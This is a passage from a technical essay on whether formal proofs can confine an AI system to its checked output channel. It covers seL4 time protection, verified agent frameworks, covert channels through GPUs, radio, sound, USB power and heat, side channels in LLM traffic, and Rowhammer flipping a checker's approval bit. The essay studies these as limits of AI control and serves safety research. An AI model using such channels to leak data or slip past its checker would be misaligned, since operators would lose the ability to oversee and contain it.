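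The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, reports that the proof of isolation is now also complete for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, again under listed assumptions.

### Protecting time as well as memory

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Bob can fill it with his own data, wait while Alice's program runs, and then time how long each item takes to read back. The slow items are the ones her program pushed out, so he learns which parts of the cache it used. Alice's program needs no permission to leave this trace, because every memory access leaves one.

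*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) argued that operating systems should prevent timing leaks by default, as they already prevent programs from reading each other's memory. It proposed that domains never share hardware whose state affects speed. The kernel either divides that hardware between domains or resets it whenever the processor switches domains.

Which method works depends on the cache. The kernel chooses where in physical memory to put each page of a domain's data, and in a large cache this determines which part of the cache, called a colour, the page can occupy. A cache of size S that can hold w items in each slot has S/(wP) colours, where P is the size of a page. With 4-kilobyte pages, a 1-megabyte cache with w = 16 has 16 colours, and the kernel can give eight to Alice and eight to Bob. A 32-kilobyte cache with w = 8 has only one colour, so the kernel can't divide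 it this way and has to flush it at every switch. The kernel also has to flush other state inside a processor core, such as the tables the core uses to guess which way a program will branch.

Flushing and colouring are not enough by themselves, because Alice and Bob both use the kernel, and even code that neither can change leaves traces in the cache when it runs. Ge and colleagues therefore give each domain its own copy of the kernel. They also require the copies to follow a predictable pattern when accessing the little data they must share, and they disable or divide up all interrupts except the timer's.

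The time a flush takes can also leak information. The processor has to write modified data back to memory before it can clear the cache, so the flush takes longer if Alice has modified more data. To hide this difference, the kernel must wait after every flush until the longest possible flush time has passed.

To confine a program that is trying to leak information, Ge and colleagues allow only one domain to run at a time, because programs on different cores could otherwise signal through the memory bus. They thought the hardware of the time probably couldn't prevent this. For cloud computing, where customers' programs run side by side and can contact the outside world anyway, they try to prevent only eavesdropping, not deliberate signalling.

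### What the hardware has to promise

Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) argued in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the kernel's part in time protection could be proved correct for any hardware that meets a stated contract. Buckley and colleagues wrote such a contract and a machine-checked proof that depends on it.

The main obstacle was that processors reorder instructions and manufacturers don't publish the rules by which caches discard data, so nobody outside a chip company knows the exact sequence of memory accesses. Buckley and colleagues get around this with the touched-address set, which contains every address that might be used while a domain runs. They prove their result for all sequences of accesses within the set. They don't need to know which sequence occurs, as long as the whole set lies in the running domain's part of memory, apart from a small amount of kernel data that they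 treat separately.

The proof accounts for where Alice's secrets end up in the hardware. Some end up in the state of the core, and the flush removes them before Bob's turn. Others end up in her colours of the larger cache, where Bob can't observe them. The secrets may also affect how long the switch takes, but the wait hides any variation.

For this to work, the hardware has to provide:

- an instruction that resets everything in the core that could affect speed, with a known maximum duration
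- larger caches that really do keep colours apart
- a way to wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt
- timing that depends only on specified things, so that the time to flush the core, for example, depends on nothing outside the core

If a buffer somewhere in the core survives the reset, the first promise is false and the proof no longer applies. Ge and colleagues found that the mainstream Intel and Arm processors they tested contained state that no instruction could reset. Nils Wistoff and colleagues later added fence.t, an instruction that resets such state, to an open-source processor core based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

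Trying to write the proof also exposed a mistake in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had the kernel load all its shared data into the cache at each switch, which was supposed to leave the cache in the same state every time. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary memory accesses can reliably do this unless one knows the cache's rules for discarding data. They now think the kernel can avoid the problem by sharing only its schedule, which it always reads in the same order.

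Their theorem depends on the hardware behaving as specified and on further proofs about the kernel. It covers only one core and excludes heat, power draw, sound and radio emissions. As of 2023, they had made little progress on extending it to the C code.

A less obvious limit, which matters more for AI, is that the theorem covers only domains that are completely isolated from each other. In a system it covers, the grid controller could not send its byte to the checker. Adding a one-way link from domain A to domain B creates new timing channels. When A sends B a notification, the kernel writes to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on what B has been doing. A can measure the delay and learn about B, even though the link is supposed to carry information only from A to B.

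### Progress in 2025 and 2026

*Time Protection*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group that developed seL4, still says that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. The work stopped when an Australian grant ran out and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur. PlanV, a Munich company, is to verify the hardware that implements fence.t, and a RISC-V task group is considering whether to add the instruction to the standard.

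Faster processors, which execute instructions out of order, have more hidden state to reset. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) describe a version of the instruction that they built for one such processor, and report that it closed every timing channel they tested inside the core. This is encouraging, but channels they didn't test could remain open.

*Granite* (2026) describes a way to prove that a processor design meets a timing contract. One such contract, for cryptographic software, lets timing depend only on the addresses a program uses, the conditions on which it branches, and the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. A careful programmer can keep secrets out of all three. The contract doesn't help confine an AI system that tries to leak a secret, because the system can encode the secret in the addresses it uses, and timing is allowed to depend on those. Still,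 the method shows how a claim about a chip's timing could be proved from its design.

Progress on the kernel side has been slow. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) explains that the original plan broke many of seL4's existing proofs. Those proofs rely on reading memory changing nothing, but once the model keeps a set of touched addresses, each read can change that set. After the team had repaired some of the proofs, more than 685 were still broken.

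The team has since changed its approach. In an undergraduate thesis, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. In the abstract of a talk for the seL4 Summit, Sison (2026) promises results on one key aspect of the proof down to the C code, but describes the verification as ongoing. The team has also built one-way links that are meant to have no timing channels in either direction, but has yet to verify them. The arrangement that an AI with an output channel would need is therefore still unproved.

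### Proving the layer around the AI

A kernel proof covers memory and messages, so it cannot establish whether an AI agent should be reading a given file. Moon and Varshney give a proof at a higher level, about the agent's framework, which is the ordinary program that turns a language model's output into file reads and calls to other software.

The proofs don't establish anything about the model itself. They are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no contents that returns a value of type Action. Since the procedure doesn't specify how that value is chosen, Dafny accepts a proof only if it works for every possible value. The proofs therefore hold even for an AI that always picks the worst available action.

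In each step, the AI issues an action a in state s, the framework produces a boundary event e, and the state becomes s′. A boundary event is the formal model's record of an effect on the outside world. If the framework refuses the action, the event records no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. PocketFlow's policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. If the workspace is /work, a request for /work/notes.txt produces a read, and a request for /private/keys produces an event with no effect.

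The proof uses two models of the framework. M is abstract and simple, and I follows the framework's actual operations. I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. The starting states of M and I match.
2. Whenever I takes a step from a state that matches one of M's, M can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the new states match too.
3. If M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's matching step satisfies I's policy.

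Theorem 3.2 shows that if M satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions and I refines M, then every step of I satisfies its policy, no matter how the AI chooses its actions.

To prove this, take any run of I. By the first condition, it starts in a state that matches M's starting state. By the second, M has a matching step for each step of I, so M has a run with exactly the same actions. Every step in that run is safe, because M is safe for every sequence of actions. By the third condition, I's steps are safe too.

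So far this is a theorem about I, a mathematical object. Corollary 3.3 extends it to the running program by assuming effect exclusivity, which means that every externally visible effect of the program is represented by an event in I. Under that assumption, all those effects satisfy the policy. In the theorem, the AI appears only as a sequence of actions, so nothing else about its computation could make a difference. The corollary applies to a real system only if the AI's computation makes no difference there except through its actions, and Dafny can't check that.

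Moon and Varshney name three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof may fail, in which case Dafny rejects it. An effect may bypass the modelled events. Or the policy may not capture what people wanted.

The published lemma for PocketFlow requires every recorded file path to start with the name of the workspace, but such a path can still lead outside it. For example, /work/../private/keys starts with /work, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the workspace. This is not a problem if the program resolves such paths before checking them, but Dafny would accept the proof of the lemma whether or not it does.

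### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. An information barrier normally hid the framework's code from the step that derived the safety property, so that this step couldn't produce a property that merely described whatever the code did. For comparison, they also ran the system without the barrier.

Each specification had to pass three tests before the final check. It had to be valid Dafny, and two altered versions of the proof had to fail, one with most of its content removed and one with a plausible mistake added.

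They tried two workflows, with four runs in total. One was an agent that reads files through an interface with four kinds of action, and the other was an agent that retrieves documents to help it answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. That is much faster than the decades of labour behind seL4, but PocketFlow is deliberately tiny and its policy is simple.

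One of the accepted specifications was much weaker than it looked. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety property had places only for tools and approved tools. Behind the barrier, the language model treated each document as a tool, so the proof established that the agent read only approved documents. Without the barrier, the model kept documents and tools separate, as they were in the code, and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. An empty list automatically satisfies "every tool call is on the approved list", so the proof succeeded without restricting which documents the agent could read.

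The three tests missed this because they examined a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list mentioned in the safety property can contain something. That would catch a list that is always empty, but not an effect that nobody has made a list for.

They also compiled the verified code to Python and gave it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled program recorded only permitted events. This is reasonable evidence that it handles its inputs correctly, but the test can't detect bypass paths, because an effect that bypasses the program wouldn't appear in its record.

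### Does a more capable AI weaken the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as AI systems become more capable. Methods that train an AI to behave well depend on what it has learned, which a more capable AI may be better at hiding. Their guarantee depends instead on whether the formal model matches the running program, and they describe this match as a property of deterministic code.

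For actions inside the interface, the theorem holds however intelligent the system is, because it already covers the worst possible sequence of actions. How much it rules out depends on the interface. If one of the permitted actions is to run any command on the computer, the theorem still holds but rules out very little, as Moon and Varshney acknowledge. They therefore recommend narrow interfaces.

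The problem is with effect exclusivity. A more capable system may be better at finding flaws in the code beneath the interface. These flaws exist whether or not anyone can find them, but they do harm only when something triggers them.

Suppose there are ten such flaws, and the AI finds and uses each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one bypass is

P(B) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

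This is about 1 percent for a weak system with p = 0.001 and 65 percent for a stronger one with p = 0.1, although the code and the proof are the same. The guarantee is independent of capability only if there are no flaws, because P(B) is then zero for every p. Effect exclusivity assumes that there are no flaws.

Moon and Varshney give Copy Fail as a good example of such a flaw. It lets an ordinary program take control of a Linux machine, and it went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. Even if an agent framework on an affected machine had a perfect proof, its safety would have depended partly on nobody, including the agent, finding the flaw first.

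In reply, Moon and Varshney rely on the sandbox that they recommend putting underneath. They add that when the model and the running program differ, engineers can trace the difference and fix it, however capable the AI is. Both points are sound. If engineers fixed five of the ten flaws, the stronger system's chance of a bypass would fall from 65 to 41 percent. However, Moon and Varshney themselves rank the evidence for sandboxes in the weakest category, because it comes from testing a finite number of cases. A sandbox makes a bypass less likely, but the system's overall safety still depends on how capable the AI is.

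A verified kernel could take over part of the sandbox's job. If the AI ran in one seL4 partition and the framework in another, the AI could not tamper with the framework's memory, as long as the kernel proof's assumptions held. The AI could still exploit a bug in how the framework reads its messages, because neither proof covers that code. Both proofs would also still depend on the hardware.

| Proof | What it covers | What it assumes or leaves out |
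|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, 2009 | seL4's C code does only what its specification allows | Correct compiler, assembly code and hardware |
| Sewell and colleagues, 2011 | Programs change only what their capabilities permit, and can't gain authority beyond the policy | The same, plus a correct initial distribution of capabilities |
| Murray and colleagues, 2013 | Information flows between partitions only as the policy allows, through memory, registers and kernel state | One processor, no DMA, only the timer interrupt, no shared external devices; leaves out fine-grained timing |
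| Buckley and colleagues, 2023 | No secrets remain where the next domain could detect them by timing, if the kernel and hardware meet stated conditions | One core and completely isolated domains; leaves out heat, power, sound and radio emissions, and the C code |
| Moon and Varshney, 2026 | Every modelled event satisfies the policy, whatever typed actions the AI issues | Effect exclusivity and a suitable policy; leaves out timing, side channels, hardware behaviour and the meaning of messages |

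## How can a computation send signals without using its output channel?

The kernel proofs leave out heat, power draw, sound, radio emissions and most of timing. All of these depend on what a machine is computing, so a program can signal by varying them, and anyone who can measure them can receive the signal. Researchers have measured such channels on ordinary hardware at rates from about one bit an hour to 44 million bits a second.

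### Two levels and a lot of noise

A program can send a bit by setting a physical or shared quantity to one of two levels, for example by keeping a processor busy or leaving it idle. The receiver measures the quantity to tell which level was sent. The two sides have to agree beforehand on what the levels mean and how long each bit lasts. A side channel involves no such agreement, so the observer has to work out how the quantity depends on the computation.

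Other activity in the machine or the room adds noise, which the receiver can reduce by averaging. Suppose the two levels differ by δ, and each measurement has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the receiver picks the nearer level, she goes wrong only when noise pushes the average more than δ/2 towards the other one. Setting δ/2 equal to three standard deviations, which makes her wrong about once in 740 bits, gives

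n = (6σ/δ)².

Take the 200-watt grid controller and an outsider who can read only the meter for the whole building. If the rest of the building's load varies from second to second with a standard deviation of 2,000 watts, then n = 3,600, and the controller can send one bit an hour. Halving the signal makes each bit take four times as long, but no signal is so weak that n becomes infinite. (Real noise often drifts slowly, and averaging removes drift less well than this.)

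In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) describe a channel that delivers one bit every 1,000 seconds and gets a quarter of the bits wrong. They write that noise leaves the compromise "postponed but not prevented", because a spy who wants the answer to a single yes-or-no question can wait for the answer to repeat and reach 99 percent confidence after about five hours.

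### When is timing part of the output?

The designated output channel can carry an unapproved signal through the timing of its output. If the grid controller may send its byte at any moment during the hour, and someone tapping the wire can time it to the second, there are 3,600 possible moments. The choice among them can carry log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits, which is more than the 8 bits in the byte. A checker that examines only the byte's value doesn't block this timing signal.

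As long as O is just the number, this signal takes a bypass path. The engineer can close the path without adding arrival times to O by having the checker hold each byte and release it exactly on the hour. The arrival time then never varies, so it carries no information.

Unlike its timing, a message's length is determined entirely by its text, so an observer who learns something from the length has learned it through O. The checker may well have missed it, as it missed the message in the choice between 136 and 137. How a system splits a message is more like timing, since the same text can be sent in ten pieces or in forty.

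### Eavesdropping on encrypted chats

Most commercial language model services stream their replies, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so an eavesdropper can see how long each piece is and when it arrives.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much the sizes and arrival times of a reply's encrypted pieces reveal about the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering from the recorded sizes and times, then tested them on 20 wordings not used in training.

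The eavesdropper needs no software on the user's computer or the service's. A companion post, Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), names a government with access to an internet provider and a stranger on the same Wi-Fi as possible eavesdroppers. The eavesdropper needs recordings to practice on, but she can make them by querying the same service herself.

McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and they put random guessing at 50 percent. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The paper's text gives the threshold as 98 percent, but its results show only 12 models above that. The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

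Size mattered much more than timing for most models. With Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100 percent and timing alone gave 64 percent. So most of this leak probably comes from the length of the text and doesn't bypass the output channel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with a score of 83 percent from timing and 79 percent from size. It sent about 18 tokens at a time, which blurs their individual lengths.

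McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, a classifier set to catch a fifth of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. But even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had gone into the test without setting off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there would be about 13 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively, and Microsoft warns that they are limited by the volume and variety of the data.

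Microsoft reported that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself had deployed protections by November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, and Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical at that level. That may be right, since a score in the low nineties can still leave an eavesdropper with far more false alarms than hits. But the padding hides only the sizes of the pieces, so an eavesdropper with a better classifier could still use their timing.

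Some leaks come from how the service computes the reply. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those it accepts. More tokens are accepted per round when the text is predictable. If the service sends each round's tokens together, the packet size reveals how many were accepted. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that eavesdroppers have used this to identify users' queries with over 90 percent accuracy. According to the survey, the information leaks mainly through packet sizes and the boundaries between rounds, and less through elapsed time.

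The attacker's accuracy depends a lot on the method of speculative decoding. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reproduces figures for four methods, with the models set to give varied replies. The attacker was right 99.6 percent of the time against REST but only 24 percent against EAGLE, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

This leak is a bypass path if O is the text of the reply. Two machines can send the same sentence, but their traffic will look different if only one uses speculative decoding. Checking the sentence can't reveal that difference. An engineer could remove the leak by sending tokens at a fixed rate in fixed-size pieces, but this would make replies slower and use more bandwidth.

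Shared caches create a similar path between customers. To save work, a service may store its processing of the start of one customer's prompt and reuse it for any prompt that starts the same way. A matching prompt gets a faster reply, so a customer can guess how someone else's prompt starts and learn from the delay whether she was right. *Mirage* (2026) notes that each guess reveals a few bits at most, so an attacker has to send many related prompts, which makes her traffic recognisable. The proposed defence keeps reusing the stored work but delays the reply as if the service had started from scratch, just as a kernel can be made to wait for the longest possible flush time. The service still saves computation, but its customers no longer get faster replies.

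### Programs that share a graphics processor

Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and operators often let several programs share one. A program on a shared GPU can signal by varying its load, just as Lampson's program does. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) measured this signaling on three generations of NVIDIA hardware, using a standard feature that runs different users' programs on one GPU at the same time.

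The two programs shared no data. But a GPU consists of many small processors (132 on the H100 tested), and all programs running on the same processor fetch data through a shared unit. The sending program signaled by either crowding that unit or leaving it alone, and the receiving program detected the difference by timing its own fetches. On the H100, this carried 44 million bits a second with an error rate below 1 percent. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte file would take about five hours to send.

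To reach this rate, Han and Talbot ran a sender and a receiver on every one of the small processors, and both sides followed the GPU's own clock from a starting time fixed in advance. Their result contradicts the assumption that programs with no common data can't communicate. The channel has also become faster with newer hardware. On older GPUs, it carried 20 million bits a second on the V100 and 27 million on the later A100. Han and Talbot attribute the increase to more small processors and a shorter time per bit on each.

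The receiver in this experiment was another program on the same chip, so the signal had not yet left the computer. A channel like this matters when the receiver has an outside connection that the sender lacks. Lampson's transitivity rule wouldn't help here, because it applies only to programs that the sender calls, and the sender never calls the receiver.

Han and Talbot also found that one program can slow another without sending it a message. If one program keeps the fetching unit full, a program that starts later on the same part of the chip can hardly fetch anything. On the H100, this made a matrix multiplication from NVIDIA's library up to 563 times slower. If the grid's checker shared a GPU with the controller and normally took 10 milliseconds per byte, at that slowdown it would take more than five seconds. The delay would be harmless at one byte an hour, but a checker that had to approve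 a byte every second would fall further and further behind. The slowdown was at most about 14-fold on the older V100, and a program that made no fetches barely slowed down.

Han and Talbot point out that dividing a GPU into partitions, each with its own small processors, stops this attack. NVIDIA calls this feature Multi-Instance GPU and intends it to isolate customers who don't trust each other. But the partitions still share some hardware. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied the GH200, which joins a GPU to an ordinary processor so that each can use the other's memory. Counters in the GPU record how often it reads each region of the ordinary processor's memory, and the driver moves heavily used regions closer to the GPU.

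All the partitions draw on one pool of counters, which has room for about 360 to 380 regions. If one customer's program uses up the pool, it delays the moves that another customer's program is waiting for. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to build a covert channel between two isolated partitions. It carried 8,500 bits a second with 1.5 percent of them wrong, or 15,500 with about 5 percent wrong. At the lower rate, a 256-bit encryption key would cross in about 0.03 seconds. Neither program needed administrator rights, but both had to be on the same physical GH200.

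A spy in one partition could also use the partitions' shared driver as a side channel, with no help from the victim. The spy could tell which of several language models another customer was running, with roughly 90 percent accuracy or better, and could estimate the length of a prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it does not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink. Coarseness does make the side channel less serious, since the length of a prompt is usually not much of a secret, but a deliberate sender can encode any message in coarse signals. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a covert channel over the NVLink between two GPUs on Google Cloud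 machines, running at about 70,600 bits a second with an error rate of 4.8 percent. Both ends of that channel were inside one virtual machine, so it didn't cross from one customer to another.

Time protection would address this kind of sharing, but its proof covers only a single core of an ordinary processor, which is very different from a GPU.

### Power, radio, sound and heat

Isolating the machine from other programs and the network closes the channels above. An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks and may have only one user. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University and his colleagues have spent more than a decade finding ways for malware to send data out of such computers anyway.

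Moving data in and out of a computer's memory makes currents change rapidly, which causes the wiring to give off radio waves. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, wrote a program that alternated between heavy memory traffic and rest, and he picked up the pattern with an antenna and a radio receiver. At 100 bits a second, his tests on three desktop PCs had no errors at any distance up to 7 metres. At 1,000 bits a second, the signal reached 3 metres, with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong. A 4,096-bit encryption key would take about four seconds to send at the higher rate.

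The sender's program must be on the computer, but it needs no network card or speaker. The method also worked from inside a virtual machine, with under 1 percent of bits wrong, although Guri notes that heavy activity elsewhere on the machine might disrupt it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on software isolation, because even if the virtual machine perfectly keeps the program out of other programs' memory, the program can produce the signal by using its own.

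Guri tested distances of up to seven metres. At 100 bits a second there were no errors even at seven metres, so that distance is not safe. A slower signal or a better antenna would presumably reach farther. A metal enclosure would block most of the signal.

*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), his newest study in this line, uses sound. Malware on a computer plays two tones that are too high for most people to hear, and malware on a smartwatch picks them up through the watch's microphone. The watch can then pass the data on over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. With a laptop as the sender, he reports no errors at 5 bits a second up to 9 metres. At 50 bits a second, the error rate was zero at 4 metres and 12.5 percent at 6 metres. These results contradict the assumption that a computer without a network connection can't reach a device that has one.

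The experiment is good evidence that the path exists, but weak evidence for any particular range or rate. Nearly all the error rates are multiples of 1/24 (about 4.2, 8.3 and 12.5 percent), which suggests that each comes from a message of about 24 bits. A message that short gives only a rough estimate. Even if a receiver gets all 24 bits right, the true error rate could be as high as 12 percent. Some results are also erratic. At 50 bits a second from the laptop, the error rate was zero at 7 metres, 100 percent at 8 and zero again at 9. (A rate of 100 percent presumably means the watch decoded nothing, since random guesses would be right half the time.)

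Much of the evidence on air gaps comes from this one group, so independent work is valuable. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) of Korea University sent signals by controlling a computer's USB ports. Their program made an attached phone start and stop charging, or a mouse switch on and off. The phone carried 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second and the mouse 1 bit a second, so a 256-bit key takes between 4 and 21 minutes. They also picked up a radio signal from the USB cable, but only when the antenna touched it.

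The program needed administrator rights, which is much more access than Guri's radio signal requires. It didn't work with every device, and a user might notice that a phone keeps starting and stopping charging. But monitoring USB data would not catch it, because the program sends its message by controlling the power.

Choi and colleagues also compare eight earlier channels, five of them by Guri and colleagues. Varying a processor's load changes the current the computer draws from the mains, and a sensor on the power line can read these changes at 10 or 1,000 bits a second, depending on the set-up. The processor's magnetic field carried up to 5 bits a second to a phone. Heat was the slowest channel. A computer can warm a neighbouring one enough for the neighbour's temperature sensors to detect it, but this carried only 1 to 8 bits an hour, so a 128-bit password would take at least 16 hours.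 The experiments were run under different conditions, so these figures give only a rough ranking.

The table sets out the main experiments. The one on chat services has no bit rate because nobody was sending a message.

| Study | Path and setting | Rate and errors | What sender and receiver needed | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Talbot, 2026 | Crowding of a data-fetching unit; two programs on one H100 GPU | 44 million bits/s; under 1% wrong | Own programs side by side on each small processor, and a common clock | Programs that share no data can't communicate |
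| Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2026 | Shared counters; two partitions of one GH200 | 8,500 bits/s; 1.5% wrong | Own programs in both partitions; no administrator rights | Partitions isolate customers from each other |
| McDonald and Bar Or, 2025 | Size and timing of encrypted replies; anywhere along the network route | No bit rate; best classifier above 97% for 17 of 28 models | No sender; observer needs the traffic and practice recordings | Encryption hides the topic of a conversation |
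| Guri, 2024 | Radio waves from memory; desktop PC to antenna | 100 bits/s at 7 m, no errors; 1,000 bits/s at 3 m, 2–4% wrong | Malware on the PC; radio receiver nearby | A computer without a radio can't transmit |
| Guri, 2025 | High-pitched sound; laptop to smartwatch | 5 bits/s at 9 m, no errors; 50 bits/s at 6 m, 12.5% wrong | Malware on both devices; a speaker and a microphone | A disconnected computer can't reach a connected device |
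| Choi and colleagues, 2026 | USB power control; phone on a cable, or a mouse in view | 0.2–0.25 bits/s by phone, 1 bit/s by mouse; some devices gave no signal | Administrator rights on the PC; an app on the phone, or a person watching | Monitoring USB data is enough |

### Does anyone have to be listening?

Some bypass effects, such as the data centre's load swings or a crowded GPU that slows down the checker, do harm without any receiver. But a secret leaks only if someone or something picks up the signal.

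In the GPU experiments, the receiver was a program written for the purpose and run on the same hardware. Guri needed a radio within a few metres or an infected watch. Proctor and Neumann pointed out that a receiving program is unnecessary if the sender can produce a signal that a person can read directly. In Choi and colleagues' iPhone test, for example, someone watched the charging indicator. Proctor and Neumann also noted that some secrets leak with no malicious program at either end. If the secret is how busy a system is, anyone who shares the system can learn it by noticing delays.

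An operator might therefore accept that signals can leave the machine by other paths, and try to guarantee that nothing receives them. For the grid controller, this could mean running no other programs on its processor, keeping phones and watches out of the room, and putting up a fence some distance away. These precautions are sensible, but whether the controller affects the world only through its output channel would then depend on everything near it as well as on the controller itself.

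It's hard to be sure that such a list is complete. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) found that ordinary embedded devices with no radio can receive radio signals. The wiring on their circuit boards acts as an unintended antenna, and a chip that converts voltages to numbers reads the signal. An operator who checked only for radios would miss these devices. Staat and colleagues needed malicious code on the receiving device, and they aimed to get commands into an isolated system, not data out of it. Incoming commands are not a bypass path, but they could tell a program what to send and when.

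In all the covert-channel experiments, the researchers wrote the sender specifically to transmit a signal and knew what the receiver should look for. No AI system found or used a covert channel in any of them. A language model that can only produce text might also face obstacles that the researchers did not. It has little control over memory traffic, because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every token, and it would need an outside partner who knew the code. An AI that can write and run its own programs faces fewer obstacles, because it could run a program like Guri's. Putting that program in a virtual machine would not by itself stop the signal.

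These obstacles may make such signalling unlikely, but a guarantee that covers arbitrary behaviour can't rely on them. The screening-off equation has to hold for every computation c, including Guri's program, regardless of who wrote it or whether an AI would ever come up with it. Automated design has even produced circuits that exploited stray signals without anyone planning for it. A proof therefore has to account for every path that any program could use.

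The alternative is to restrict c. For example, an engineer could prove that the grid controller runs only one fixed program whose memory traffic never varies. That could be a good guarantee for a simple controller, but it loses the main advantage of the checker on the wire, that nobody had to understand the controller.

Proctor and Neumann had seen developers of secure systems remove the channels they could and leave the rest, including most timing channels, because removing those would have made the systems impractical. They suspected the developers of assuming that a channel too hard to remove must also be too hard to exploit, which they thought was so clearly wrong that nobody would say it openly.

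## How can a computation change memory it has no permission to write?

A program can corrupt another program's data by reading its own memory very fast. In many memory chips, repeatedly opening the same row of cells flips bits in nearby rows, even if those rows belong to another program. Engineers call this Rowhammer. Unlike a leak, it needs no receiver, and the flipped bits can belong to the program that checks the AI system's outputs or to an output that the checker has already approved.

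### How reading one row changes another

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and to read any cell the chip has to open its row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. The charge leaks away, so the computer regularly refreshes every row by reading the bits and writing them back at full strength. In DDR3, the standard memory of the early 2010s, this happens every 64 milliseconds.

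Each time a row opens and closes, it disturbs nearby cells, and some of them leak charge faster. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports errors after as few as 139,000 openings. At about 50 nanoseconds each, these take about 7 milliseconds, well within the refresh interval. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, the refresh writes back the wrong bit.

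They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, from all three major manufacturers, and in every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. A program with no special privileges could cause the errors on Intel and AMD computers. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023), who co-wrote this work, calls it the first detailed scientific study of the effect. The industry had known about the effect since at least 2012, when Intel filed patents on "row hammer".

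Kim and colleagues point out that the errors break two rules that memory should obey. Write m(x) for the contents of address x before an access and m′(x) for the contents afterwards. The rules are:

- reading address a: m′(x) = m(x) for every x
- writing v to address a: m′(a) = v, and m′(x) = m(x) for every other x

Proofs about software rely on these rules at every step. The seL4 proofs, for instance, assume that the hardware follows the rules, so the proofs don't apply to a chip that breaks them. A reference monitor can't stop the program either, because the program only reads memory it has permission to read.

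### One flipped bit on the grid

The grid's checker was originally a separate device on the wire. Suppose the operator saves money by running it on the controller's computer, where the two programs share memory chips. Every hour, the controller stores its byte in memory. The checker checks whether the byte is safe and stores one approval bit. A small driver program then reads both, and sends the controller's byte down the wire if the approval bit is 1 or a safe replacement if it is 0.

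Engineers prove two theorems about this software:

1. The checker stores 1 only if the controller's byte is safe.
2. The driver sends the controller's byte only if it reads 1.

The engineers' proofs about the checker and the driver guarantee that the driver sends the controller's byte only if it is safe, provided that the driver reads the same value the checker stored. Suppose a line is down and the controller asks for 255. The checker correctly finds this unsafe and sets the approval bit to 0. Before the driver reads the bit, the controller's memory accesses flip it to 1, and the driver sends 255. Both programs did what the engineers proved they would do, but the driver read a different value from the one the checker stored.

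A flip can also change the byte itself after the checker has approved it. In binary, 137 is 10001001. If the leading 1 becomes 0, the number becomes 9, and the plant drops from about half power to almost none.

Whether this counts as a bypass path depends on where one measures O. If O is the byte on the wire, the screening-off equation can still hold, since 255 has the same effect on the grid however it got there. But nobody approved that byte, so the proof doesn't bound its effect. If O is the byte that the controller submits to the checker, the flip is a bypass path, because it lets the controller change the byte on the wire without going through the checker.

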